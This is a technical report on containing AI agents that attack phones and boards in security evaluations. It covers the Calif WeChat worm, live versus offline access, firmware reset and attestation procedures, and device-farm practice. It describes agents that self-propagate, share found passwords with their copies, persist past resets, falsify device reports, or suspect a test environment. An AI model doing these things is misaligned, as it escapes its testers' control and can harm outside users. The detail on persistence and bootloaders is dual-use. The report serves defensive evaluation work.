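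Calif says its team judged how to test the worm safely, but does not describe how it isolated the phones or the accounts. Its timeline suggests the accounts were on the live service, because Calif lost access to them from 25 to 28 July, starting the day after it reported the flaw to Tencent, WeChat's owner. Neither Calif nor TNW's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm* gives a reason for the ban. Tencent later blocked the exploit for all users on its own servers, which it could hardly have done unless the calls depended on those servers.

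If the three accounts had only each other as friends, the worm could not have spread beyond them. If one of them had an outside friend, only the worm's code or the people running it could have protected that person. The team did provide some supervision. TNW quotes Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, as saying that the team had to "babysit the entire process", but in context he was talking about the effort needed to get a working worm, not about watching for an escape.

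The worm demonstration was finished on 11 August. Tencent released app versions that mitigated the flaw on 21 August, and on 28 August Calif confirmed that a server-side block was protecting all users. The block may have started earlier, so users of the app, which has more than a billion accounts, were vulnerable to the finished worm for at most 17 days. Calif warns that a single laboratory accident could release something similar. There are no reports that anyone outside the demonstration was affected, but this is weak evidence about the containment because nobody has published what measures were used.

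Testers who need a signed-in app should create a new account for each bench, with no outside contacts, payment method or personal recovery address. They should not use one account on several phones, because anyone who controls a Google account, for instance, can remotely install apps on any phone signed in to it, which would connect benches that the firewall keeps apart. A closed list of contacts stops a worm like Calif's, but an agent with full control of the account could send friend requests to strangers and try to persuade them to accept. A separate test server run by the app's owner, with no real customers' accounts on it, is safest. This requires the owner's cooperation, and Calif could not have asked for that before it knew about the flaw.

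The bench's own passwords need the same care. In one Toronto run, the team accidentally included a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The agent found the passwords, shared them with its other copies and spread much faster. When the researchers stopped the copies by hand, they missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. The passwords worked only inside the isolated network, so the mistake spoiled one run but harmed nobody.

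### Whether agents should have live internet access

Those who favour live access argue that an offline test may underestimate what an agent can do, because real attackers read new advisories, download tools and look up source code. One of Irregular's results depended on a fix that developers had published less than an hour before the run. If an agent fails only because it lacked a page that any attacker could have opened, the test misses a risk to the public that it was supposed to find.

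Isolation can also make an agent look more capable than it is. After Tencent's change, an exploit that still worked on a phone connected to a local imitation of WeChat would have failed against the real service. Carriers' message filters and app stores' malware checks also run on servers that an isolated phone never contacts. An offline phone also behaves oddly, which may encourage an agent to conclude that its environment is not real.

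One argument against live access is that it puts people outside the test at risk, and they have not agreed to take part. Testers can restore a phone, but they can't recall a worm or restore a stranger's data. The risk also grows with the ability being tested. Live access is safest with weak agents, which have the least use for it, and most dangerous with agents that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. AISI's experience in July shows that a judgement made for earlier models can quickly go out of date.

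The Toronto experiments weaken the argument that agents need a live connection to use fresh information. Their worm ran on machines with no direct internet access, yet it exploited three flaws that had become public after its model's training ended. It used published advisories supplied while it ran. But the team had set up the machines with those flaws and knew which information and packages would be useful. With a real phone, nobody knows in advance what the agent will need, and a missing file could prevent the only workable attack.

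On balance the evidence favours an offline bench with a large, recent store of documents and software. The best reason for an exception is to test defences that exist only on somebody's servers, and the owner of those servers should agree to it first. The proxy's log lists everything the agent requested and did not get, so testers can see how much realism they are losing. If the missing items are harmless, testers can add them to the store and repeat the run. If the agent keeps requesting something that only a live service could provide, they can report the result as a lower bound on the agent's capability.

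## Firmware specifications and persistence studies: what reflashing removes

An offline test bench protects other people's systems during a run, but the testers still have to clean the target device afterwards. The published phone evaluations don't describe their resets, so this section relies on specifications and malware studies. The specifications, from Google, Apple and the developers of board software, describe what each kind of reset should overwrite. The malware studies show what has survived a reset in practice, though none of their cases involves an AI agent.

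### Four kinds of reset

A device divides its storage into partitions, which hold such things as the bootloader, the operating system and the user's data. Resets differ mainly in which partitions they overwrite.

| Reset | What it overwrites | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Working memory | Everything in storage, and sometimes code that reinstalls itself on the way down |
| Factory reset | User data and most settings | Changes to the operating system or firmware |
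| Reflashing the operating system | System partitions, and user data if the tester asks for it | Changes to the bootloader, the modem or a second copy of the system |
| Rewriting all reachable firmware | All of the above, plus the bootloader and modem firmware | Changes to chips that the image doesn't cover, version counters, one-time fuses |

Cutting a device's power can remove malware that survives a restart. FIRESTARTER, a backdoor on Cisco firewalls that American and British cyber agencies described in April 2026, reinstalls itself whenever the system signals it to stop. According to Eclypsium, it survives restarts and firmware updates, and only a full power cycle removes it.

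A factory reset leaves the operating system in place. *Methods for persistence in Android Malware*, a university thesis, demonstrates an app that survives a reset and runs again when the phone starts. The demonstration used a rooted phone, so the app began with root access, which an agent would first have to gain.

Reflashing an Android phone does not always replace its bootloader and modem firmware, so a laboratory that reports only that it reflashed its phones may have left both in place. The single command in the Android Open Source Project's *Flash with Fastboot* writes the boot, recovery and system partitions, and only checks their compatibility with the bootloader and modem firmware already on the phone. Google's script for its own phones also installs a bootloader and modem firmware, according to the instructions reprinted in Android Sage's *Google releases Factory Images for Nexus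 and Pixel devices* (2017).

### What verified boot checks

Verified boot checks the signature of each start-up stage before running it. It begins in the boot ROM, code that the chip's maker fixes in the silicon. According to A-SIT Plus, an Austrian security company, the boot ROM checks the first bootloader, which then checks the operating system. The phone's maker keeps the private signing key, and the phone stores the matching public key where software can't change it.

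The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes two ways a phone checks its partitions. It loads a small partition whole, calculates a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes) and compares the hash with the signed value. Larger partitions don't fit into memory, so the phone checks each piece as it reads it. The phone won't boot if it finds an error at start-up, and it normally restarts if it finds one later.

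Neither check covers user data, which changes constantly and so can't carry the maker's signature. An agent might leave a file there that attacks the phone again at every start without invalidating any signature. A factory reset would remove such a file. On a locked phone with sound verified boot, erasing the user data probably removes most of what an agent leaves behind, and reflashing matters mainly when the agent has bypassed verified boot. Testers can't rule that out, particularly in FrontierCyber's challenges where the goal is access that survives a reboot.

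These documents describe how a well-built phone should behave, but real phones vary. The Android Open Source Project's guide to its verified-boot code states that "must" is only a recommendation to phone makers. The Android compatibility rules in the Android Open Source Project's *Device Integrity* also only recommend protection against older firmware for parts such as the modem and camera. In a 2024 talk at the Black Hat security conference, researchers showed that a Samsung bootloader read image files from an archive without checking the archive's signature at start-up.

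### Locked and unlocked bootloaders

A locked bootloader refuses new software from a cable and starts only an operating system with a valid signature. An unlocked one shows a warning, but accepts new software from a cable and starts an operating system without a valid signature. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, every change between the two states wipes the user's data and requires confirmation. Somebody normally has to confirm by pressing a button on the phone, so that malware can't unlock the bootloader.

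Testers have to unlock a Pixel to write a factory image to it. Leaving it unlocked would save time on the next reset but make it an easier target. The agent could alter the operating system and keep its access through a restart without defeating verified boot. Apps that check for an unmodified phone would refuse to run. A persistence result from an unlocked phone is therefore poor evidence about the phones people carry. Relocking after every reset avoids this problem, but it requires two button presses, a second wipe and a longer wait, so a laboratory needs more phones.

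An agent with enough control of Android may be able to interfere with unlocking the bootloader. The Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader* says the bootloader should refuse to unlock unless the owner has allowed it in Android's developer settings. That permission survives restarts and factory resets, so testers can grant it once and leave it. But such an agent could withdraw it, and the testers would then have to start the compromised system to grant it again.

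Installing a full update file avoids the problem because it works on a locked phone. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* calls this method "typically easier and safer" than using a factory image. The update leaves the user's data in place, so testers also have to do a factory reset. It relies on the recovery software already on the phone and cannot restore an older build. It seems reasonable to use update files after routine runs and factory images after any run in which the agent may have reached the boot process.

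Testers who need a modified system, perhaps one with extra logging, can install their own signing key on an unlocked Pixel phone and then lock it again. The phone will start software signed with either that key or Google's, with rollback protection still on. It shows a warning at every start, and the extra logging changes the target, but the agent still has to deal with verified boot.

### Version counters and paired slots

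Without rollback protection, an agent could get past verified boot by using the maker's own old software. After taking temporary control of the phone, it would install an older version with a valid signature and a known flaw, restart into it, and use the flaw to make its access permanent. Rollback protection prevents this with a stored version counter that stops the device from loading older software.

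On Android, each signed image carries one or more version numbers, and the phone keeps a stored number for each. It accepts an image only if

rollback_index[n] ≥ stored_rollback_index[n], for every n.

Suppose one image has the numbers 42 and 101, and a newer one has 43 and 103. A phone that has stored 42 and 101 will start either image. Once it has stored 43 and 103, it will refuse the older one.

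The stored numbers don't necessarily rise as soon as somebody installs an update, because many Android phones keep two copies of the system, in slots A and B. The phone runs from one slot while it installs an update in the other. If the new system repeatedly fails to start, the bootloader switches back to the old one, as the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* explains. Android's guide recommends raising the stored numbers only after the new system has worked, so that the phone can still return to the old one. Testers who reflash only one slot may therefore leave the agent's changes in the other.

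Android's guide requires a phone to set the operating system's counters to zero whenever its lock state changes, so testers should be able to reset them. The bootloader may have a separate counter that testers can't reset. Copperhead, which develops a hardened version of Android, notes that increasing a version number in a chip's fuses can't be undone, and that this conflicts with testing old releases.

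Pixel owners ran into this conflict in May 2026. 9to5Google's *Pixel 10’s May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026) reports that that month's update raised the bootloader's version on four Pixel 10 models, which can no longer start older Android 16 builds. Google had done the same to the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 families in May 2025. If one of Irregular's snapshots required a Pixel 10 to run its April 2026 software, an automatic update during preparation would permanently rule that phone out of the snapshot. The phone would be clean and could still be used in a later snapshot.

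The same update made it easier to ruin a phone. After the first successful start, the unused slot still holds a bootloader with the old version number. If testers then write a faulty build to the active slot, the phone falls back to the unused one, its counter blocks the old bootloader, and the phone can't start. To prevent this, Google advises installing the full update once more, which replaces the old bootloader in the other slot. A laboratory that reflashes its phones after every run has many more chances to make this mistake than an ordinary phone owner.

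### Apple's restore process

Apple gives testers less choice of software version. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, its server receives measurements of each piece of software to be installed, the device's unique chip number and a random value. If Apple still permits that version, the server signs the result for that one device, which checks the signature at start-up. The chip number prevents testers from copying an authorised system from one phone to another, and the random value makes it hard to save an authorisation for later.

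Apple can stop signing older versions of iOS with known flaws. An iPhone already running one can keep running it, but a full restore installs a version Apple still signs. Testers who need an older version may therefore be unable to reuse a phone for the same test after restoring it. They could instead erase the phone's data and settings, which keeps the version but does not rewrite the operating system. Testers might accept that if the agent never got beyond an ordinary app, but it would be hard to justify if the agent controlled the kernel.

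Restoring also requires a connection to Apple, which conflicts with keeping the bench offline. A Mac can store the downloaded software for several phones, but Apple must still authorise each phone separately. The restore computer therefore needs a narrow firewall exception that the control computer doesn't have. Testers should restore over a cable, because a Mac then installs a full copy of the system, whereas an over-the-air update contains only the parts that need changing. Apple says its secure boot also covers the recovery modes, so a compromised operating system shouldn't be able to imitate them easily.

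### Parts that an image may not reach

The description of Google's factory script covers the bootloader, the modem firmware and the operating system. Other chips in a phone also have their own firmware. One is the secure element, a separate chip that protects keys, such as the Titan M in Pixel phones. Another is the storage controller, which decides where data is physically stored in the flash memory. Every read passes through this controller, so if an agent had altered its firmware, the controller could in principle return clean data during a check and different data at start-up.

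Fuses are tiny switches in a chip that can change only once. Chip makers use them for keys and version numbers. Android's developers list fuses, the first-stage bootloader and partitions for the sensor hub (a small processor that handles motion and similar readings) among the "critical sections" that a phone needs to reach its bootloader. Running software should not be able to modify these sections. This protects the sections from the agent but makes them harder for testers to restore.

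An agent would usually need another flaw or a stolen signing key to change the firmware in one of these chips. This is unlikely in an ordinary run, but reflashing a standard image can't rule it out.

Development boards are often more exposed. Many start with U-Boot, a free bootloader. U-Boot's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* states that verified boot does not protect the bootloader or its environment, a set of saved settings that can include start-up commands. An agent that can write to either may control the board before any signature check. For boards with paired slots, U-Boot's instructions put the choice of slot in a small partition called "misc", which is easy to forget when flashing a new system.

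The bootloader may be on a different chip from the operating system. A Raspberry Pi 4 stores it in a flash chip on the board, so a tester who swaps the memory card replaces the operating system but not the bootloader. Many boards also have a second processor for USB debugging, with firmware that the control computer can update. An agent that took over the control computer could change that firmware, and rewriting the main chip would not undo the change.

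One advantage of boards is that their boot ROM recovery modes are often easy to reach. Software can't alter the boot ROM, so it still works when everything in flash is suspect. According to Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone’s Hardware Safe?* (2025), the boot ROM on MediaTek phone chips accepts a few repair commands over USB or a serial line if it finds no valid bootloader. On many boards, a switch or pin selects a similar mode.

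### Malware that survived updates and resets

The clearest case of a change below the operating system is RayInitiator, a bootkit from 2025 that attackers wrote to Cisco ASA 5500-X firewalls. A bootkit is malware that loads before the operating system, and this one survived both restarts and firmware upgrades, according to Security Affairs' *UK NCSC warns that attackers exploited Cisco firewall zero-days*. The affected devices had no secure boot. NCSC, the British cyber security agency, noted that every targeted model was at or near the end of its support and recommended replacing or upgrading them where feasible.

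Cisco later released fixed software that checked the bootloader for this damage during the upgrade. A particular log file on the device afterwards could indicate tampering. Test benches can also include routers that lack secure boot. Updating the firmware through such a router's own web page is a weak reset, because the previous agent may have altered the software that performs the update.

With the Keenadu backdoor, the supposedly clean firmware used for reflashing can itself be infected. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that the security company Kaspersky had found Keenadu in the firmware of Android tablets from several brands. The attackers had got into the process that builds the firmware, so the infected files carried valid signatures. One model's infected firmware dated back to August 2023. Sophos explains that the backdoor is in a library that every Android app loads, which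 gives it access to all of them.

Verified boot would accept such a tablet, and reflashing it with the maker's file would reinstall the backdoor. According to CyberInsider, Kaspersky advises people to stop using an infected device if no clean firmware is available. A test on one of these tablets could also produce a misleading score, since an agent might successfully attack the tablet by finding and using the existing backdoor, which would be weak evidence that it can defeat Android.

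On the whole, these cases support Android's account of what verified boot is for. RayInitiator worked on devices that lacked the protection, and Keenadu entered the image before the maker signed it. Neither broke a sound chain of signatures on a locked phone. But these are only the cases investigators found, and a change to a modem or storage controller would be much harder to find.

### The 2026 MediaTek flaw

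A flaw in the boot process of MediaTek chips shows why testers need to know which software a phone runs first, as well as its Android version. Researchers at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, connected a switched-off CMF Phone 1 to a computer by USB. They recovered its PIN and decrypted its storage in 45 seconds without starting Android, according to Android Authority's *Security researchers broke into a MediaTek-powered Nothing phone in just 45 seconds*. They did this by reading the root keys from which the phone derives other secrets, according to TechRadar's *'Smartphones were never designed to be vaults'*.

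Official descriptions of the flaw are much milder. MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) rates it as medium severity and lists 35 affected chips. Tenable's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) reports that someone with physical access may be able to read the device's unique identifiers. Testers who look only at severity ratings could easily overlook the flaw, even though a control computer has physical access over USB.

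MediaTek sent phone makers a fix in January 2026. Restoring an affected phone to an older snapshot may bring the flaw back, which would make results misleading unless the test is meant to include it. As officially described, the flaw lets an attacker read secrets but not change software, so it does not by itself give the attacker persistence. But if the root keys are fixed in the chip, reflashing won't replace them. If an agent has obtained those keys and its notes or files survive anywhere, the phone may stay vulnerable in later runs.

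Ledger's earlier work on a MediaTek boot ROM concerned a separate weakness that software can't repair. The researchers had to open the phone and disturb the chip with electromagnetic pulses, and MediaTek doesn't think consumer chips should have to withstand such attacks. An agent connected only by cable can't produce those pulses.

### Why the device's own report is weak evidence

The simplest check after a reset is to read the phone's software version over ADB, but an agent that still controls the operating system can falsify it. The agent can also falsify a hash that the phone calculates from its own files, and could even imitate a bootloader screen.

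Hardware-backed attestation makes the check harder to fake. A separate computer sends the phone a random number, called a challenge. The phone's protected hardware creates a new key and a signed certificate for it containing the challenge and a description of how the phone started. The computer then checks that the signature leads back to a trusted root certificate and that the challenge is the one it just sent, so an old certificate would fail. The Android Open Source Project (2016) recommends doing this check outside the phone, because a compromised phone may misreport the result.

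Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* lists the contents of the certificate. For a test bench, the most useful are:

- whether the bootloader is locked
- whether verified boot succeeded, and with whose key
- a hash of the software that verified boot covers
- the patch levels of the operating system, the maker's own components and the boot software

Google provides a tool that calculates the expected hash from a factory image for the Pixel 3 and later phones, so testers can compare it with the phone's actual hash.

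Attestation describes only how the phone started, so a phone can still pass after an agent has taken over its kernel. Testers should therefore restart the phone from a complete power-off and attest it before anything else runs. Even then, a pass doesn't cover the user's data or chips outside verified boot, and a Keenadu-style image would also pass. The protected hardware could also have flaws, which is a particular worry on a phone whose root keys have leaked.

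In a rack of identical phones, a compromised phone might pass the challenge to a clean neighbour and return the neighbour's answer. Isolating the benches from each other prevents this, and Android can also attest a phone's serial number, which identifies the phone that answered. The Auditor app's service, attestation.app, instead pairs each phone with an outside verifier through a key that stays in the phone's hardware. It can detect downgrades and tampering. Pairing suits a phone that keeps its data for months, but a full wipe deletes the key, so a test bench would have to pair the phone again after every reset.

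### Resetting a Pixel phone

The following procedure is for a Pixel with paired slots after a run in which the agent may have gained deep control. It assumes the owner's permission to unlock is still on.

1. Stop the run, disconnect the phone's networks, save the logs and move the cable to a separate restore computer. Put a marker, which is a harmless file with a unique name, in the user's data. Then cut the power. The battery makes this awkward, so a laboratory may want to replace it with a supply that a switch can turn off. Otherwise, somebody has to force the phone off with its buttons.
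2. Hold the key combination for the bootloader while the phone starts. ADB can also send the phone there, but only by asking the operating system that the agent may control.
3. Check the factory image against the checksum that Google publishes. Unlock the bootloader, confirm with the phone's button and run the full script, which writes the bootloader, modem firmware and operating system.
4. Let the phone start once, install the full update file for the same build, and restart. Both slots should now contain known software.
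5. Return to the bootloader and lock it, again confirming with the button. This wipes the user's data a second time and should clear the operating system's version counters.
6. Turn the phone off completely, start it and verify it from another machine by attestation. Newer phones may need a connection to Google to obtain the certificates, in which case this belongs in the online preparation before the run.
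7. Record the image's checksum, the attested hash, the patch levels, the bootloader and modem versions and the phone's serial number on a machine that the phone can't reach.
8. Search for the marker. If it is still there, the reset has failed, whatever the other checks show.

A marker in the user's data tests only the easiest part of the reset. Testers should also run a fuller test on a spare phone that no agent has attacked, with markers in both slots and every other partition they can write to. They need to repeat it when they change the phone model, the software or the procedure. A pass shows that the reset clears those places, but not whether it clears the secure element or other chips where the testers couldn't put a marker.

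### Resetting a development board

A Linux board that uses U-Boot needs a different procedure because its maker may not provide a lock or attestation. However, testers can usually access its storage directly.

1. Put markers in each storage area, then cut all power. Serial and debugging cables can feed a little current into a board, so disconnect those too.
2. Use a relay on the restore computer to select the boot ROM's recovery mode. If the board has none, attach a programmer directly to the flash chip.
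3. Load a known program into the board's memory and use it to overwrite everything writable. That includes the main storage, any separate boot areas, the external flash, U-Boot's environment and the partition that records the choice of slot.
4. Rewrite the debugging chip's firmware, or bypass that chip with a separate probe that testers also restore after each run.
5. Read every area back and compare its hash with a copy on another machine. An external programmer gives the best evidence, because the data doesn't pass through the board's processor.
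6. Write-protect the external flash if the board and the test allow it, which is the closest many boards come to relocking. Then return the board to its normal start-up mode.
7. Start the board and read its lock state and version counters, for which U-Boot has commands. These answers are worth something only because the third step replaced U-Boot.
8. Record the hashes, counters and any readable fuses, and search for the markers.

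Some counters are in a protected area of the storage chip that ordinary writes can't change, so they may differ from the record even after a perfect reset. Testers using a scarce board such as Morello should practise the whole procedure before the first run, because an untested recovery mode may fail when they need it to repair a bootloader that an agent has damaged.

### Leftovers that distort the next run

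A leftover can affect a result without being malicious. If an agent damages a system partition, an Android phone may restart and then switch to a mode in which it shows a warning and reports read errors to apps instead of restarting. It is supposed to stay in that mode until somebody installs a new system. In one version of the mechanism, the phone detects a new system by its hash, so rewriting the same build might not clear that mode. The next agent would then attack a phone that handles errors differently because of the previous agent's damage.

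Data from earlier runs can also remain outside the device, where reflashing doesn't remove it. A test account's messages, contacts and list of linked devices stay on the provider's server, and some may return to the phone at the next sign-in. Using a new account for each run avoids this, but testers can't always create one. Files in a shared package store or on the control computer can also carry one agent's work over to the next.

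Testers can check their results for effects of anything that survives reflashing. If they assign models to phones at random and record which phone each run used, an unusually high success rate on one phone is a reason to examine it. If they always test the older model first, something left over from its runs could make the newer model look better than it is. A few runs on newly bought phones with identical software would be a useful comparison.

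### When to retire a device

Testers should stop using a device in security tests if it still fails verification after a second full reset, or if a fuse has changed without explanation. They should also stop if the agent demonstrably controlled a chip that they can neither rewrite nor read from outside, because nobody can then say what state the device is in, even if nothing seems wrong with it. If they only suspect that the agent controlled such a chip, the decision is harder, and a laboratory might set the phone aside and compare it with an untouched one first.

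Users quoted in Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026) report that a Pixel can enter recovery states that only Google's internal tools can fix. An interrupted flash can cause this, so a laboratory that reflashes constantly should expect to lose some phones even if no agent ever damages one.

A retired phone should not go to an employee or a second-hand shop, because it may still contain whatever made the testers distrust it. The same applies to its control computer's debugging probe and any storage that the laboratory couldn't verify. If a phone has only moved past an old snapshot, testers can reuse it for newer software once it passes the ordinary checks.

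## Operating records from device farms

A laboratory can reset and check one phone by hand, but with forty it needs software to hand out, prepare and take back the devices. App makers and Linux developers already have such software because they have run device farms (racks of phones or boards that many people share over a network) for more than a decade. Security researchers have built farms too. Drake (2014), in *Researching Android Device Security with the Help of a Droid Army*, described a collection of always-accessible Android devices for large-scale security research. Drake considered physical devices necessary because the code behind the same attack surface could differ completely from one phone to another.

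Two open systems cover most of what a test bench needs. DeviceFarmer, formerly OpenSTF and usually called STF, lets people operate Android phones from a web browser. LAVA runs scripted tests on boards with nobody present. KernelCI, which tests new Linux kernels on boards in many separate laboratories, uses LAVA in a large share of them. AWS Device Farm and Google's Firebase Test Lab are commercial services that rent out time on phones in their own racks. All of these farms mainly run ordinary tests, so their records show how the equipment fails by accident but not how an agent might make it fail.

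### One job from reservation to release

LAVA gives each device a state (Idle, Reserved or Running) and a separate health value. According to LAVA's documentation, the health values include Good, Bad, Maintenance and Retired, and administrators use them to control whether the scheduler may use a device. DeviceFarmer also supports booking and can divide a collection of devices into partitions, according to OW2's *DeviceFarmer*.

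AWS Device Farm queues each job and usually starts it within minutes. AWS lets a job run for at most 150 minutes, and Google allows 45 minutes on a physical device. Either limit would have ended the runs in Anthropic's incidents long before the agents finished.

LAVA's *Health-Check* describes a job that the scheduler runs regularly on each device to check that it works. If the job fails, LAVA marks the device Bad and sends it no more work until an administrator clears it. LAVA's developers recommend running the check only with a "golden image", a build known to work, so that a failure points to the device or its surroundings rather than to new software. In the canonical-ci-engineering mailing list's *Offlining a failed device via jenkins* (2013), an engineer described checking every device in a LAVA laboratory once a day by flashing a known image, starting it and running a simple test. The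 checks were good at catching failing devices, especially ones with SD cards. The laboratory also ran them on every device after upgrading LAVA, before accepting new jobs.

A LAVA job normally specifies the system software it needs, and the control computer installs it before the test. The phone services keep the phone's existing operating system and install only the customer's app. They then run the test, collect logs, screenshots and video, clean the phone and release it.

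Cleaning varies a good deal between device farms. The table adds two more commercial services, described in Sauce Labs' *Real Device Cleaning Process* and BrowserStack's guide to its private devices. The detail about how STF ends a session comes from DroidsOnRoids' *android-device-cleaner*, a tool for cleaning STF phones more thoroughly.

| Farm | Cleaning after a session | Limits |
|---|---|---|
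| STF | Uninstalls the session's apps | Only if the session ends cleanly; accounts may stay signed in |
| AWS Device Farm, shared phones | Uninstalls the app and runs other cleanup tasks | Data can persist, especially from use outside the app |
| Firebase Test Lab | Removes app data and resets settings | Reflashes only phones that accept a custom recovery image |
| Sauce Labs | Removes apps, files and accounts, and resets settings | No factory reset; restarts shared phones at every tenth cleaning |
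| BrowserStack, private phones | Returns the phone to its factory state, or keeps the user's data | The customer chooses |

AWS gives two accounts of what happens to a phone when it can't confirm that the cleaning worked. In its developer guide, AWS promises a factory reset before the phone goes back into use, but in its FAQ, it says the phone will no longer be available. The difference hardly matters for an app test, but a phone whose operating system was attacked could still be compromised when it returns to the shared pool after a factory reset.

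### Power, cables and buttons

The most detailed public account of running such a rack is an early README for STF, from about 2015. CyberAgent, the Japanese company that developed the system, was using it for more than 160 devices. Its preferred computer served 28 of them through four powered USB hubs. Staff usually had to intervene about once a week, mostly because of USB problems. Cables failed, whole hubs disconnected, one make of extension card died from static electricity, and system updates turned off USB debugging. The best hub had a physical switch and stayed off after a power cut, so phones could run out of battery over a weekend.

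On a test bench, the same faults could hide an attack. Phones on an app farm routinely drop off USB and reconnect, but on a test bench the agent may also have changed how the phone identifies itself. The control computer's supervisor should log how each device identified itself before and after it disconnected. Testers can ignore a short dropout if nothing has changed and the phone passes its next check.

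Boards are easy to switch off remotely with a relay or a network-controlled power socket, and LAVA's administrators can configure the commands that operate it. Some USB hubs can also cut power to individual ports, but others accept the command and leave the power on, so testers should measure the power at each port before relying on it.

Phones are harder to shut off remotely because they have batteries. An external supply that replaces the battery has to imitate its sensor connections, because many phones won't start without them, and it has to handle sudden peaks in demand. A weak supply would cause crashes that look as if the agent caused them. If the battery stays in, an emergency stop can only cut the phone's network and USB data connections while the shielded box contains its radio signals, and someone still has to turn the phone off.

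The need to press buttons by hand is the other obstacle to running a rack unattended. Sauce Labs says it avoids factory resets between sessions because they need manual intervention and would take too long. A laboratory can automate the button presses needed to reset and relock a Pixel with small motors or with relays wired to the contacts under the buttons.

Using a relay to press a button weakens the protection that a physical press provides. If the control computer operates the relay, an agent that takes over that computer can also press the button. The relay should instead be connected to the restore computer or the supervising network, and it should have no power during a run.

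When a device stops responding, operators normally try the easiest remedy first. The STF developers found that a restart usually helped, and that moving a troublesome phone to a simpler USB connection sometimes did. If cutting the power does not bring the device back, the next steps are the bootloader's key combination, the boot ROM's recovery mode and, for a board, a programmer attached to the storage chip. Testers should rule out a flat battery before they blame the agent, because a drained phone may need to charge before it responds.

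### Published figures on failures

Farm operators publish very few figures, and the only one for batteries comes from the STF developers. In about two years, they had one battery swell until the casing split. If all 160 devices had run for two years, that would be one case in 320 device-years, but the collection was still growing, so the total running time was probably shorter and the rate higher. One event is also too few for a reliable rate, and the phones are now more than ten years old.

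The phone with the failed battery still worked and reported full battery health, so software monitoring would have missed the problem and somebody has to look at the phones. The developers let idle screens turn off, and warned that an underpowered hub makes a phone repeatedly discharge during use and recharge afterwards. An agent developing an exploit may keep a phone busy for a day or more inside a closed metal box that holds the heat. Many phones can limit their own charging to protect the battery, but a reset may erase that setting, and an agent in control of the phone can change it. A timer on the power supply avoids both problems.

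There appear to be no published failure rates for the phones in AWS Device Farm or Firebase Test Lab. AWS doesn't charge for tests that end in a device or system error, so such errors do happen. Google tags some phones "reduced_stability" and describes the number of phones online only as High, Medium or Low. Figures for heat and reset time also seem to be missing, even though Sauce Labs gives time as one of its reasons for not doing factory resets. A laboratory planning a rack will have to time its own resets.

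The operators describe remedies for flaky runs, which fail for reasons unrelated to what they test, but don't report how often they occur. *Sheriffing/How To/Mobile Trees/Firebase Test Lab* explains that Mozilla's tests retry automatically when Test Lab returns an inconclusive result, which signals an infrastructure problem. Google offers an option that reruns the whole test after any failure.

Testers shouldn't copy that second policy. If an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a phone in one run, allowing up to two reruns after a failure raises its chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Counting any success as a pass would therefore more than double the score. Retrying only after infrastructure errors is fairer, provided the agent did not cause the error. Before retrying, testers should find the cause and give the agent a different, clean device. They should also report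 how many runs they repeated.

### Assumptions that fail when the user is an attacker

The STF developers built the system for colleagues they trusted. They warn that a malicious user who knows how it works can control any device at any time, even one that somebody else is using. A reservation in STF is therefore only an agreement between users. The system's internal processes also communicate without encryption. The warning that devices are not completely reset is still in a much more recent copy of the STF documentation.

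If 28 phones share one control computer, an agent that takes over the computer gains access to 27 phones the testers didn't give it. STF identifies each phone by its USB serial number, but STF's developers owned a cheap model whose number was 0123456789ABCDEF. The records of two such phones would overwrite each other. An agent that controls a phone may also be able to change the number it reports, so a farm should identify each phone by the port it is plugged into.

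Health checks only catch devices that behave as if they were broken. A phone under an agent's control may start normally and pass the simple test. Shen (2020) asked on a LAVA mailing list why only some failed jobs led to a health check. The reply, written from memory, was that LAVA runs one after an infrastructure error but not after a timeout in the test itself. That rule is sensible for kernel testing, but when an attacking agent's run times out, it may well leave the phone partly compromised, so every run should end with a full reset and an external check.

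The commercial farms expect some abuse. AWS keeps devices physically apart and blocks wireless traffic between them. If somebody tries to gain full control of a shared phone, the service automatically removes it from the pool and a person reviews it. But AWS admits in *Configuration vulnerability analysis and management in Device Farm* that some phones run old, vulnerable software and that it can't guarantee it will catch a malicious app that exploits this software. A tester who rents a shared phone therefore can't be sure what the previous customer left on it.

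Shared phones also put the farm's other customers at risk. Both companies publish their phones' network addresses so that customers can let the phones through a firewall to reach private servers. In *VPN connection for Firebase Test Lab devices*, Sherif (2022) asked Google for dedicated addresses, worried that strangers could get in the same way. A Google employee replied in January 2023 that this was not possible, that all the phones were a shared resource, and that any of them might be running untrusted third-party code. An agent on such a phone would reach the internet from addresses that other companies allow through their firewalls.

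### What the services' terms allow

AWS's service terms rule out most of what a phone security test involves. They forbid customers to root, unlock or jailbreak any Device Farm device, install persistent software, carry out network discovery, or reset a phone in a way that interferes with the service. The ban covers "any" device, so renting a private phone does not avoid it, although AWS lets private phones run custom system images. An agent would break these terms just by attempting a FrontierCyber challenge that aims for persistence. An older answer on AWS re:Post lists the services that customers may test for weaknesses, and Device Farm is not among them.

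Google has no comparable list for phones. Its terms of September 2026 place Test Lab under the general Google Cloud Platform agreement. The Google Cloud acceptable use policy bars customers from testing the services for vulnerabilities unless their agreement expressly permits it, and from gaining unauthorised access to the equipment that provides them. The policy does not specify whether rented phones count as equipment, but they probably do. Testers should get written permission before they start.

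Even with permission, AWS phones would be unsuitable for some tests. They have no mobile connection and can't send text messages, which rules out the challenges that begin with a text message. They also have internet access over Wi-Fi, which an isolated test is supposed to avoid.

Confidentiality is also a problem when an agent may find a zero-day. AWS reserves the right to pass customers' app and test packages to third parties for automated security checks. It keeps logs and video for 400 days unless the customer deletes them sooner, and it does not encrypt stored data from physical devices. Google's on-call staff can read a customer's logs when asked to debug a problem. These arrangements are ordinary for app testing, but a working exploit for a current phone needs tighter control.

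### Changes for racks that host attacking agents

A laboratory that attacks real phones will normally need its own rack. It can keep much of the existing software, particularly LAVA's scheduling and health states, but it has to change how a device moves between those states. After a run, the device should go to Maintenance instead of Idle. It becomes available again only when a machine outside the test bench has confirmed the reset. Each reservation should cover one agent and one device, from the start of preparation until that confirmation. Otherwise agents could leave each other files on a shared phone, as OpenAI's agents did in their package store.

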